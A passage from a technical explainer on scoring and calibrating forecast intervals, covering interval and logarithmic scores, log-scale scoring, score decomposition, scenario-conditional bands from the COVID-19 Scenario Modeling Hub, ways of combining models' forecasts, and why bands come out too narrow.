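If the forecast is a single number, both scores equal the absolute error, so a reader can compare point forecasts and distributions on the same scale. Bracher and colleagues computed both scores for 26 models forecasting US influenza in 2016–17 and found that the scores agreed almost perfectly. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater-based disease forecasts, describes the weighted interval score as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

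Researchers often split this score into the parts that come from width, from forecasts that were too high and from forecasts that were too low, which helps explain why models score differently. For example, two of the influenza models had one-week-ahead bands of about equal width but average scores of 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points, so the difference came from the penalties. Coverage alone would have favoured the model with the worse score, because its 80% bands covered 88% of outcomes, which is closer to 80% than the other model's 100%.

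### When two proper scores disagree

Another proper score, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so higher scores are better. It ignores how much probability the forecaster gave to nearby values, whereas the interval scores and the CRPS depend on distance from the outcome.

Bracher and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed on a given day. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31. Forecast G has a mean of 80 and is sharper, with a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190, far above both forecasts.

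| | Forecast F (wider) | Forecast G (sharper) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 | F |
| Weighted interval score (lower is better) | 105.3 | 88.9 | G |

The weighted scores in the table come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the slightly different scores in the 2021 paper. The ranking is the same.

F gave the outcome a probability of about 85 in a million and G about 62 in a million, so the logarithmic score favours F. But most of G's quantiles are closer to 190, so the weighted interval score favours G. Bracher and colleagues argue that G may have been more useful to a hospital. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G, both far too few, but G's is the smaller shortfall. They add that the logarithmic score may be a better choice if a single badly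 misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

The choice of score also affects how severely the reader judges overconfidence. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster gets the mean right but reports a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2.

| Score | Loss from halving the spread | Loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval score for the 90% band | 52% | 60% |
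| CRPS | 8% | 16% |
| Logarithmic score | 0.81 | 0.32 |

The logarithmic losses are given as differences because percentages of that score mean little. Halving the spread worsens the logarithmic score two and a half times as much as doubling it does, but worsens the CRPS only half as much. The CRPS penalizes narrow forecasts less because it includes many values near the centre of the distribution, where too narrow a forecast does little harm.

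Two of the 26 influenza models had this fault. Their central predictions were fairly accurate, but they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. They did comparatively well on the weighted interval score but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. A reader mainly worried about bands that are too narrow should therefore look at the coverage and interval score of the outer bands, because a weighted average can hide misses in those bands.

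The logarithmic score is minus infinity if the forecaster gave the outcome no probability. The organisers of the influenza challenge cut it off at −10 to prevent this, but the result is no longer a proper score. Readers also can't compute the logarithmic score from a set of bands. If the outcome falls outside the widest band, they would have to guess how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. Even with perfectly calibrated 98% bands for more than 50 US states and territories, about one outcome a week would fall outside its band.

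### Large numbers dominate the average

The interval score is in the same units as the outcome, so targets with large numbers count for more in an average. With normal errors, the expected score of a correct 90% band is 4.13 times the standard deviation. A county where the standard deviation is 10 cases adds about 41 to the total, and a state where it is 1,000 adds about 4,100. A forecaster could do badly in dozens of counties without changing the average much.

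Bracher and colleagues defend this for public health. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a more serious error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and that a relative measure would treat the two alike. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. The score then measures relative error, so both death forecasts would have the same error, ln 2 or about 0.69.

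Epidemics grow by multiplication, so absolute errors penalise a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low by the same factor. Suppose there are 1,000 cases today and 2,000 in two weeks. One forecaster predicted no growth, and another predicted two doublings, to 4,000. Both were wrong by one doubling. Their absolute errors are 1,000 and 2,000, which favours the forecaster who missed the growth, but their errors on the log scale are equal.

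The interval score remains proper on the log scale. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so the 95% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95% quantile, and the forecaster's best band stays the same.

Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 European locations. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, they estimated that the weighted interval score grew roughly as the predicted number to the power 0.88. The score for a target of 100,000 cases would therefore be about 3,000 times the score for a target of 10. On the log scale, the two scores differed by a factor of only about two.

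Changing the scale had little effect on the models' rankings for any single outcome, but it changed their average scores considerably. The original scale gave the largest penalties for predicting further increases after a peak, while the log scale put more weight on failures to predict a rise from low numbers. The ensemble that combined the models came first on both scales. The log scale is probably better for a reader who most needs warning of a new wave, while one who has to plan hospital capacity at the peak may prefer the original.

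Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add a small number to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. Bosse and colleagues added 1. Their baseline model often assigned substantial probability to zero cases, which made its bands very wide in relative terms and worsened its scores. Adding a larger number reduces this effect but also gives less weight to small targets.

Taking the logarithm of the score, instead of the forecasts and outcomes, makes the score improper. In an example from Bosse and colleagues, the logarithms of the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, but a forecaster judged by the logarithm of the CRPS does best by reporting 0.9. The score therefore rewards slight overconfidence.

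Log scores are especially useful when the questions are unrelated. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 language models for 90% bands on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, with answers that ranged from fractions to very large numbers. On the log scale, a band from 10 to 20 is as wide as one from 10 million to 20 million, and an outcome 10% above the upper limit adds a penalty of 1.9 in either case. None of the models reached 90% coverage, and the closest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%.

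The models ranked differently by score than by coverage. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4 (74.6% compared with 75.3%) but had a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0% of outcomes and scored poorly because its bands were wide and still missed often. Widening them would raise coverage but would not fix bands that are in the wrong place.

Another approach is to compare forecasters only on the same question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which tests systems that forecast events, ranks them within each question and never averages the raw scores across questions. *EpiFlow* divides each model's average score by every other model's and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. The result has no units, but large targets can still dominate the averages that go into it.

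### Splitting the score into three parts

A high score can mean that the outcome is hard to predict, that the forecaster knows little, or that the forecaster knows a lot but sets the bands' limits badly. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) separates these possibilities by comparing the forecaster's bands with two other sets of bands.

The first comparison is with a constant band, which runs between the overall quantiles of the outcomes and is the same in every case. Its average score measures uncertainty, meaning how hard the outcomes are to predict without any information about individual cases. The second is with a recalibrated version of the forecaster's own bands. This keeps the information in the bands but moves the limits to where the outcomes show they should have been. Then:

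- Discrimination is the constant band's score minus the recalibrated bands' score. It measures how much useful information the bands contain.
- Miscalibration is the original bands' score minus the recalibrated bands' score. It measures how much the forecaster loses by setting the limits badly.

The score equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration. The table gives the three parts for the earlier forecasters in an unlimited record, with small differences due to rounding.

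| Forecaster | Score | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6.28 | 4.13 | 0 | 2.16 |
| Middle | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide | 6.59 | 4.13 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Better-informed | 2.06 | 4.13 | 2.06 | 0 |

The narrow forecaster's bands contain no information about individual cases, so their narrowness only adds miscalibration. The better-informed forecaster's bands are just as narrow, but they score lower than the constant band because they move with the outcome.

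Recalibration is the difficult step because a forecaster seldom issues exactly the same band twice, so there is usually only one outcome for each band. Allen and colleagues therefore use isotonic distributional regression, which assumes that higher bands go with higher outcomes. It estimates a distribution for each band by pooling outcomes from other bands in a way that preserves this order. One band counts as higher than another if neither of its limits is lower and at least one is higher.

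They tried the method on 1,000 simulated outcomes, using the ideal and climatological forecasters from the previous section and adding another. The added forecaster knew as much as the ideal one and issued equally wide bands, but shifted each band up or down by 1 at random. These bands covered 73% of outcomes and scored 6.55. The climatological forecaster knew nothing about individual cases and issued wider bands, but scored better, at 5.92. Misplacing the bands therefore outweighed the benefit of better information.

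Allen and colleagues then applied eight methods for producing 90% bands to three real datasets: school test results in Tennessee, shared bicycle use in Washington, D.C., and the number of comments on Facebook posts. All the methods had coverage close to 90%, so the usual rule would be to choose the method with the narrowest bands. The table gives four of the results for Facebook. The last column is an estimate from the other three.

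| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score | Average distance of a miss from the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 | 4.4 |
| Random forests, adjusted to each case | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 | 3.0 |
| Neural network with conformal correction | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 | 2.5 |
| Neural network without correction | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 | 1.3 |

The random forests had fairly short bands and exactly 90% coverage, but scored worse than both neural networks. Allen and colleagues found that the forests' bands were informative, with high discrimination, but also had high miscalibration. The corrected network had the narrowest bands of all eight methods, yet its score was 42% higher, and so worse, than the uncorrected network's, because its misses were about twice as far from the band. On the bicycle data, both networks had 90% coverage and an average width of 0.59, but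 the corrected network scored 0.93 and the uncorrected one 0.79.

On the school data, most of the eight methods had more miscalibration than discrimination, so they scored worse than a constant band that ignored the individual cases, even though their coverage was roughly right. A reader who compared only the methods' widths would not have noticed this. Allen and colleagues suggest that there was too little data to train the more complex models.

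The split needs a lot of data. Allen and colleagues recommend at least about 500 outcomes, and the school dataset has only 433. Comparing two bands also gives little information when one lies inside the other, because neither counts as higher. For the two neural networks on the Facebook data, only about 60% of pairs of bands could be ordered, so their discrimination and miscalibration are less certain than their scores. The method also fits the recalibrated bands to the same outcomes it uses to score them, so even a perfect forecaster will appear slightly miscalibrated in a finite record.

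### When forecasters don't state their quantiles

The interval score assumes that the forecaster was aiming for a central band, but a forecaster who labels a band only "90%" may have given the shortest band instead. Askanazi and colleagues show how this can make a comparison unfair. Their example uses a beta distribution between 0 and 1 with most of its probability near zero, and two bands labelled 75%.

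| Band | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 75% band | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Central 75% band with both limits shifted upwards | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The second band is longer and has too little coverage, but it gets the better score. For a 75% band, the interval score is best when 12.5% of outcomes fall below the band and 12.5% fall above it. The shortest band starts at zero, so all its misses, 25% of outcomes, are above the upper limit. The second band is shifted, so its limits are nearer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles. A forecaster who aimed only for the shortest band with correct coverage would choose the first band and get the worse score.

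Askanazi and colleagues looked for a score on which the shortest calibrated band would do best and which a reader could use without knowing the true distribution. They found that none of the usual candidates met both conditions, concluded that the problem might be unsolvable, and saw this as a reason to replace bands with full distributions. A full distribution contains more information, and readers can compare distributions using established proper scores, such as the logarithmic score, without knowing which quantiles a forecaster had in mind.

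Brehmer and Gneiting later proved that, in many practically relevant settings, no such score exists for the shortest band. One of their examples shows why. Distribution A spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% between 2 and 5, so its shortest 90% band is 0 to 1. Distribution B is the same except that it spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2, so its shortest 90% band is 0 to 2.

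A mixture of the two that gives B a weight of one in a million has slightly less than 90% of its probability between 0 and 1, so the shortest band that contains 90% is 0 to 2. The correct answer has jumped, although the distribution has hardly changed from A. A band's expected score is an average over outcomes, so it changes only gradually with the weight. If the band from 0 to 1 has a clearly better expected score under A, it must still have a better one when the weight of B is small enough. It is still an open question whether a suitable score exists for smoother families of distributions, such as mixtures of normal distributions.

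But Brehmer and Gneiting conclude that the difficulty disappears if whoever requests the forecasts states the quantiles in advance, for example by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles instead of "a 90% band". Every forecaster then has the same target, and the interval score is proper for it. They agree that full distributions are the gold standard, but regard a set of central bands as a sound intermediate step.

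The quantiles don't have to be symmetric. Allen and colleagues explain that the penalty rate on each side should be 1 divided by the stated probability of a miss on that side. In the first section's waiting-time example, the shortest 90% band runs from 0 to 23 minutes. Scored as a central band, it gets 43.0, which is worse than the true central band's 39.7. If the forecaster had been asked for a band from zero to the 90% quantile, the penalty rate above the band would have been 10, and the 23-minute limit would have had the best expected score. Unequal rates can also reflect unequal consequences of missing on each side, which a later section covers.

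If nobody recorded which quantiles a set of old forecasts used, the reader can ask the forecaster or count the misses above and below the bands. If nearly all the misses fall on one side, the bands may have been shortest bands, or central bands placed too high or too low. The interval score can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

Even when a band's quantiles are stated, more than one band can fit them if the outcome is a small whole number. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four different bands meet the definition of a central 80% band: 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3. Their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, but all four have an expected interval score of 3. A forecaster who always chose the widest band would look far too cautious in a count of misses, but their expected score would be no worse.

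## Judging bands that depend on a scenario's assumptions

A scenario-conditional band is a forecast band that depends on a scenario's assumptions. For example, a health agency might publish a 95% band for hospital admissions next winter, assuming that 80% of adults take a booster vaccine. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) explain in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* that such probabilities apply only if the scenario occurs, and that the model gives no probability that it will.

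When the outcome falls outside a band that depends on a scenario, the scenario's assumptions may have failed, or the model may have been overconfident even given those assumptions. To tell which, the reader has to check whether the assumptions held.

| | Outcome inside the band | Outcome outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions came true | A hit for the model | A miss for the model |
| Assumptions failed | Possibly luck | A failure of the scenario, and weak evidence about the model |

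Only the first row measures the model's calibration. Counting all four cells tests the scenario and the model together, which is fair to anyone who used the band as an ordinary forecast but doesn't show which of the two to fix.

### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Since December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has brought research teams together to project the course of the epidemic. It published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams gave bands for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next 12 to 52 weeks, for the country and individual states.

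Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another. For example, the scenarios might set vaccination at 70% or 80% and make a new variant slightly or much more transmissible. Every team ran its model under all four scenarios.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first checked whether the two levels on each scenario axis bracketed the true value, meaning that it fell between them. For example, assumed vaccine uptake levels of 70% and 80% bracket a true uptake of 76%. The researchers could check 19 of 28 possible axes against later data, and 14 of those 19 bracketed the true value.

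All five failures concerned vaccination. The scenarios bracketed actual uptake on only six of the eleven vaccination axes, but they bracketed the true values on all eight axes for variant properties or waning immunity.

The overall count probably makes the scenarios look more accurate than they were. An axis that gave weekly levels passed if the true value fell between them in at least half the weeks, so Round 3 passed with 14 weeks out of 26. The count also excludes the axes that the researchers couldn't check, and seven of those concerned either measures such as distancing or hypothetical new variants, which may be harder to anticipate. The brackets had no stated probability, so there is no nominal coverage to compare with 14 out of 19.

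A scenario can also fail because it leaves something out. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant during the projection period. These variants arrived an average of 22 weeks into the period (median 16 weeks). The scenarios were also about five weeks old when the hub released its projections.

### Selecting the weeks that test the models

To judge the models, the researchers needed cases in which the assumptions had roughly come true. They called these "plausible scenario-weeks" and selected them in two steps:

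- Once an unanticipated variant accounted for at least half of US infections, they dropped the rest of that round. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
- For the earlier weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions best matched later data on vaccination and variants. If the data couldn't separate two scenarios, they kept both and weighted them equally.

After they also dropped weeks without outcome data, 292 weeks remained. The selected projections made up 31% of all scenario-weeks.

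Neither step uses the number of cases, admissions or deaths. This is essential because picking the scenario that came closest to the outcome would make almost any set of scenarios look good. If four bands each independently contain the outcome 40% of the time, at least one contains it 87% of the time.

The closest scenario may still be far from the truth. In Round 7, both assumed vaccination levels were too low, and in Round 16 both were too high, yet each round supplied plausible weeks. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for how closely the selected weeks matched reality.

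They tested the selection another way. If the models were calibrated and the selected scenarios were closest to reality, the selected weeks should have had the best weighted interval scores. This happened in 24 of 42 combinations of round and target. In the other 18, projections with worse assumptions scored better, so the ensemble was sometimes accurate despite wrong assumptions.

### Is 79% near 95%?

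The table gives the coverage of the 95% bands in the plausible scenario-weeks. The ensemble combines all the teams' models.

| Target | Ensemble | Median single model | Middle half of single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 31–49% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 31–54% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 31–49% |

The abstracts of the published paper and its preprint, *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, both describe the ensemble's coverage as "near target levels", but only the preprint's abstract includes the example of 79%.

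The description is too generous, because the ensemble's bands for cases missed 21% of outcomes, about four times the stated 5%. If the errors were normal and centred on the forecast, the band would have to be 56% wider to cover 95% of outcomes. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though outcomes in the same round are closely related. If each round counted as a single independent outcome, 21% would be about three misses in 14, and a calibrated forecaster would have a 3% chance of missing three or more. But the rounds overlapped in time, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

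The selected scenarios were not exactly right, so failed assumptions may explain part of the shortfall, but the researchers had already removed the clearest failures. The main text says the ensemble "partially compensated for the overconfidence of individual models", which is more accurate than the abstract. By the same calculation, the median single model's bands for cases would have to be 3.7 times as wide.

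The ensemble was still useful. Its weighted interval score was 39% to 58% better than that of a naive forecast of no change. It was 41% to 104% worse than that of an ensemble of ordinary four-week-ahead forecasts, but for most weeks those forecasts could use more recent data.

### When the two causes are hard to separate

Rounds 6 and 7 covered the Delta wave. Their scenarios bracketed the variant's transmissibility, but the projections scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons: vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people changed their behaviour after a lull in early summer.

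If a scenario doesn't specify how fast protection wanes, the model's band has to allow for different rates. A miss caused by fast waning then counts against the model, even though the modellers could not have known the rate. By that reasoning, a miss caused by a new variant should also count against the model unless the scenario ruled one out. The researchers instead treated the absence of other variants as an implicit assumption. This is reasonable for scenarios built around particular variants, but it attributes many potential misses to the scenario instead of the model. Scenario designers can avoid the ambiguity by stating what each scenario excludes.

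Correct assumptions don't guarantee good projections. Round 13's assumptions about waning immunity agreed with later research, but its projections were poor, and some models' projections changed a lot with small differences in how immunity declined. In Rounds 11 and 12, which covered the first Omicron wave, the assumed values on every scenario axis bracketed what happened, and the ensemble even beat the four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and admissions.

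### Pooling probabilities and averaging quantiles

The ensemble covered about twice as many outcomes as a typical model partly because of how the hub combined the models. There are two common methods:

- Pooling probabilities, also called the linear opinion pool, averages the probabilities that the models give to the same range of outcomes. For two models, the combined probability of an outcome at or below x is F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x).
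- Averaging quantiles, also called Vincent averaging, averages the models' limits. The combined 5% quantile is the average of the two 5% quantiles, and likewise for every other level.

Suppose two models forecast normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 3. Their 90% bands run from −1.645 to 1.645 and from 1.355 to 4.645. Averaging the limits gives a band from −0.145 to 3.145, which is 3.29 wide, the same as each model's band.

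Pooling the models gives a wider band. Its lower limit is the value with 5% of the pooled probability below it. The second model has almost no probability that low, so the limit is where the first model has about 10% of its probability below it, which is −1.28. By symmetry, the upper limit is 4.28, so the band is 5.56 wide.

The table shows what happens as the two models' forecasts move further apart. "One model is right" means the outcome follows one of the two forecast distributions. "Truth is midway" means it follows a distribution of the same shape centred midway between them.

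| Distance between means | Width when averaging quantiles | Width when pooling | Coverage of averaged band if one model is right | Coverage of pooled band if truth is midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.68 | 86% | 93% |
| 2 | 3.29 | 4.57 | 74% | 98% |
| 3 | 3.29 | 5.56 | 56% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 3.29 | 8.56 | 9% | over 99.9% |

The pooled band covers 90% whichever model is right, while the averaged band covers 90% if the truth is midway between them. The variance of a pool equals the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, or 1 + 2.25 in the example. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on the means. The averaged band is therefore as narrow when the models' means are far apart as when they are the same.

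Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing how to combine forecasts based on why the models differ. If the models represent rival hypotheses, their differences reflect real uncertainty, and pooling keeps it. If they are noisy estimates of the same distribution, averaging their quantiles cancels the noise.

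The paper illustrated this with a simulated outbreak in a population of 1,000. Two models assumed that immunity wanes, so people could catch the disease again, and two assumed that it lasts. For total cases over a year, pooling scored better in 84% of simulated outcomes. The forecast from averaging quantiles had one of its peaks between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, which fell between the two outcomes that were likely under the models. For the worst week of the outbreak, waning hardly mattered, and the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Averaging quantiles then scored better in 54% of outcomes, and in 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

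Evidence from human experts mostly favours pooling if the aim is coverage. Cooke compared quantile averaging with equally weighted pooling in 49 studies in which experts had given quantiles for quantities with known values. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the calibration of the quantile averages in 28 studies and of the pools in only two. The quantile averages were sharper, which partly offset their poorer calibration.

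In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argue that averaging quantiles can give a better forecast than pooling probabilities, even when the pool is overconfident, because of the shape of the resulting distribution. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work in which averaging quantiles did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. Pooling can also make bands too wide. According to Howerton, Runge and colleagues, a pool of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the forecasts are identical.

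Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, propose a compromise between pooling and averaging quantiles. Its variance is lower than that of pooling and, under certain assumptions, higher than that of averaging quantiles. From Round 4, the hub used another compromise, a trimmed pool, which drops the highest and lowest of the models' probabilities at each value before averaging the rest. In the evaluation, the trimmed pool outperformed both the ordinary pool and the median version of quantile averaging.

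The hub's individual models produced bands that were too narrow, so the extra width from pooling helped. But that extra width came from disagreement between teams, and it would have been much smaller if all the teams had made the same mistake. A pooled band therefore may not allow for errors that the models share.

### Does excusing misses make a forecast unfalsifiable?

No scenario comes true exactly, so a forecaster can nearly always blame a miss on a failed assumption. If every miss is excused this way, no record could show that the bands are too narrow.

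The risk of overstating coverage is greatest when the forecaster checks the assumptions only after a miss. Every case in which the assumptions failed has to be removed, including the hits. Suppose 30 of 100 conditional 90% bands miss, and the assumptions failed in 40 cases, 16 of them misses and 24 hits. Removing only the 16 misses leaves 14 misses in 84 cases, or 83% coverage. Removing all 40 cases leaves 14 misses in 60, or 77% coverage.

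The main reply to the objection is that forecasters can define plausibility before they know the outcomes. For example, they might treat the booster scenario as plausible only if official uptake on 1 December is within three percentage points of 80%, and drop it once an unlisted variant causes half of all infections. If those conditions hold and the outcome falls outside the band, the miss counts against the model.

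The hub only partly met this standard. It published its scenarios in advance, but the researchers selected the plausible weeks afterwards. They warn that this could "tip the scales" in favour of the projections, because an ordinary forecast doesn't come with several scenarios to choose from. For vaccination, they also considered a second measure of which scenario was closest, and it always selected the same scenario as the first. This makes deliberate or accidental cherry-picking less likely, but it is weaker protection than a rule fixed beforehand.

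Another approach is to correct for the failed assumption instead of discarding the case. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this for 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970. Each projection assumed a path for forcing, the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy balance. They compared projected with observed warming, first directly and then per unit of forcing. The second comparison removes much of the effect of wrong assumptions about emissions.

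Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming before the correction and 14 were after it, though the average skill score stayed at 0.69. Five projections went from inconsistent to consistent, and one from 1970 went from consistent to inconsistent. Its temperatures had been about right only because it overestimated the warming per unit of forcing and underestimated the forcing, and these errors offset each other. The correction can therefore count against a projection as well as in its favor, so it isn't merely a way to excuse misses. It relies on a roughly linear relationship between forcing and warming, and works poorly when the assumed path differs greatly from the real one.

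Economists can make a similar correction. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections of Eurosystem and ECB staff?*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that wrong assumptions, notably about energy prices, explained about three-quarters of the European Central Bank's (ECB's) large errors in forecasting inflation in 2021 and early 2022. A later ECB review found that this share fell during 2022, which pointed to other shocks, such as supply bottlenecks and the reopening of the economy.

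The outcome can fall outside a band even after correcting the scenario's assumptions removes most of the error. Suppose a conditional 90% band for inflation is 1.2% to 2.8%, centred on 2%, and inflation turns out to be 6%. Rerunning the model with the actual energy prices moves the centre to 5%. The assumptions then explain three of the four percentage points of error, but if the band keeps its width, it runs from 4.2% to 5.8% and still excludes 6%.

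Even under fixed rules, a forecaster can avoid being tested by adding so many conditions that the scenario almost never comes true. If four independent conditions each have a 50% chance, the band can be tested only about 6% of the time. A reader therefore needs to know both how often the conditions were met and the band's coverage in those cases.

### What an unconditional band needs

A hospital setting next winter's budget needs a band for what will happen, whichever scenario comes true. Suppose a 95% band is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold, and they have an 80% chance of holding. Its overall coverage is then at least 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, and could be as high as 96%, depending on how often the band covers the outcome when the assumptions fail. If the assumptions have only a 50% chance of holding, the range is 47.5% to 97.5%.

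To turn scenario-conditional bands into an unconditional one, the user has to assign each scenario a probability and pool the scenarios' distributions with those weights, rather than take the range from the lowest scenario to the highest.

For example, suppose the two earlier distributions represent a winter without a new variant, centred on 0, and a winter with one, centred on 3. If the variant has a 20% chance of arriving, the unconditional 90% band runs from −1.53 to 3.68. The 90% band for the no-variant scenario alone, ±1.645, covers only 74% of outcomes. Averaging the two scenarios' quantiles with weights of 80% and 20% gives a band that covers only 72%, because only one of the two winters will happen and the average describes neither.

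The probabilities assigned to the scenarios are a judgement, even when the weights are equal. The hub chose most of its levels to fall on either side of the truth, but that doesn't make its four scenarios equally likely.

The user also has to leave some probability for futures that no scenario describes. This probability can be large, since unanticipated variants made half of the hub's rounds out of date. It should also grow with the horizon, because there is more time for surprises. These futures need their own distribution, probably a wide one, which could be based on past errors in similar projections, including the weeks when their assumptions failed.

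The exception is an assumption that the user controls, such as whether to offer boosters to all adults. A health agency choosing between two booster policies needs a separate band for each, and each band needs to pool the uncertainty about variants, behaviour and immunity.

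## Why bands come out too narrow, and why readers trust them

Most of the real bands in the earlier sections contained fewer outcomes than their stated coverage implied. Some causes lie in how forecasters build models, and these make bands too narrow even when every calculation is correct. Others lie in how people judge the limits of their own knowledge. Readers add to the problem when they take a narrow band as a sign of expertise.

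### Treating estimates as exact

Suppose outcomes are normally distributed, and a forecaster estimates their mean and standard deviation from ten past values. The usual "90%" band, the estimated mean plus or minus 1.645 estimated standard deviations, then covers only about 85% of future outcomes.

The estimated mean is usually a little off, so the band sits to one side of the true centre. This alone would lower coverage to 88%. The estimated standard deviation is also sometimes too low and sometimes too high. These errors don't cancel out, because a band that is too narrow loses more coverage than a band that is too wide by the same amount gains. Student's t distribution accounts for the errors in both estimates by giving a larger multiplier.

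| Past values | Coverage with the multiplier 1.645 | Multiplier that gives 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.2% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 84.9% | 1.92 |
| 20 | 87.5% | 1.77 |
| 50 | 89.0% | 1.69 |

With 50 values the loss is small, but this forecaster estimates only two quantities. The loss is larger for a model that estimates dozens from the same record. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) follows the statistician Politis in attributing the undercoverage of standard prediction intervals, especially in small samples, to this mechanism.

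*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested 60% and 80% bands on nine kinds of simulated series. Coverage from the classical time-series methods was below the stated level with 24 observations, but met or exceeded it with 96 or more. TimesFM-3, a Google model trained in advance on many other series, averaged between 80% and 83% coverage with its 80% bands at every series length, but its coverage in individual settings ranged from 58% to 92%.

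### Keeping the same width at every horizon

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a new random step. If the steps are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast error after h steps has a standard deviation of √h. A forecaster who works out the correct 90% band for the next step and draws it at the same width all the way along gets these results:

| Steps ahead | Standard deviation of the error | Coverage of ±1.645 |
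|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 66% |
| 4 | 2 | 59% |
| 12 | 3.46 | 37% |

By the fourth step, this forecaster does no better than the narrow one in the first section. A band of constant width can be right for a series that quickly returns to its average, because the forecast errors soon stop growing. A reader who sees such a band should check whether the series behaves this way.

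The same mistake can be harder to see in modern systems. *TinyCast* (2026) describes a network that forecasts in blocks. It uses the median forecast for one block as the actual outcome when forecasting the next, so the uncertainty in the earlier block isn't carried forward. Across all the test data, the network's 80% bands covered only 68% of outcomes.

Population forecasts run for decades, so such errors have time to grow. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compared 80% bands from three models of national fertility rates. For countries that started with fertility between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, the coverage of one model, BayesTFR, fell to about 63% in the last five years of the forecasts. Its bands were narrower than those of the other two models but had worse interval scores.

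### Choosing and tuning a model on the same data

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows which model to use. In practice, forecasters try several and keep the one that fits best, and part of that fit is luck.

Suppose a forecaster has 20 observations and tries 20 predictors, none of them related to the outcome. The best one will typically appear to explain about 23% of the variance. The errors left over are too small to represent future errors, and the useless predictor adds noise to every new forecast. A 90% band based on those leftover errors covers roughly 80% of outcomes, compared with 87.5% with no predictor.

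Tuning a model to past data also makes its bands too narrow. In an ordinary regression with k adjustable quantities and n past values, the average squared error is about σ²(1 − k/n) on the past data and σ²(1 + k/n) on new data like it. With ten quantities and 50 values, a 90% band set from the past errors covers about 82%. Statisticians usually divide by n − k instead of n to estimate the size of the errors, which raises coverage to 87%. But this correction accounts only for the quantities in the final model, not for the versions the forecaster tried and dropped.

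Combining several models can keep a forecaster from relying on one lucky choice, but averaging the models' quantiles loses the uncertainty that their disagreement represents.

### When the future stops resembling the past

Even a perfectly estimated 90% band will cover 90% of outcomes only if they keep coming from the same distribution. If their average moves by one standard deviation after the forecaster sets the band, coverage drops to 74%. If it moves by two, coverage drops to 36%, and nearly all the misses fall on the same side.

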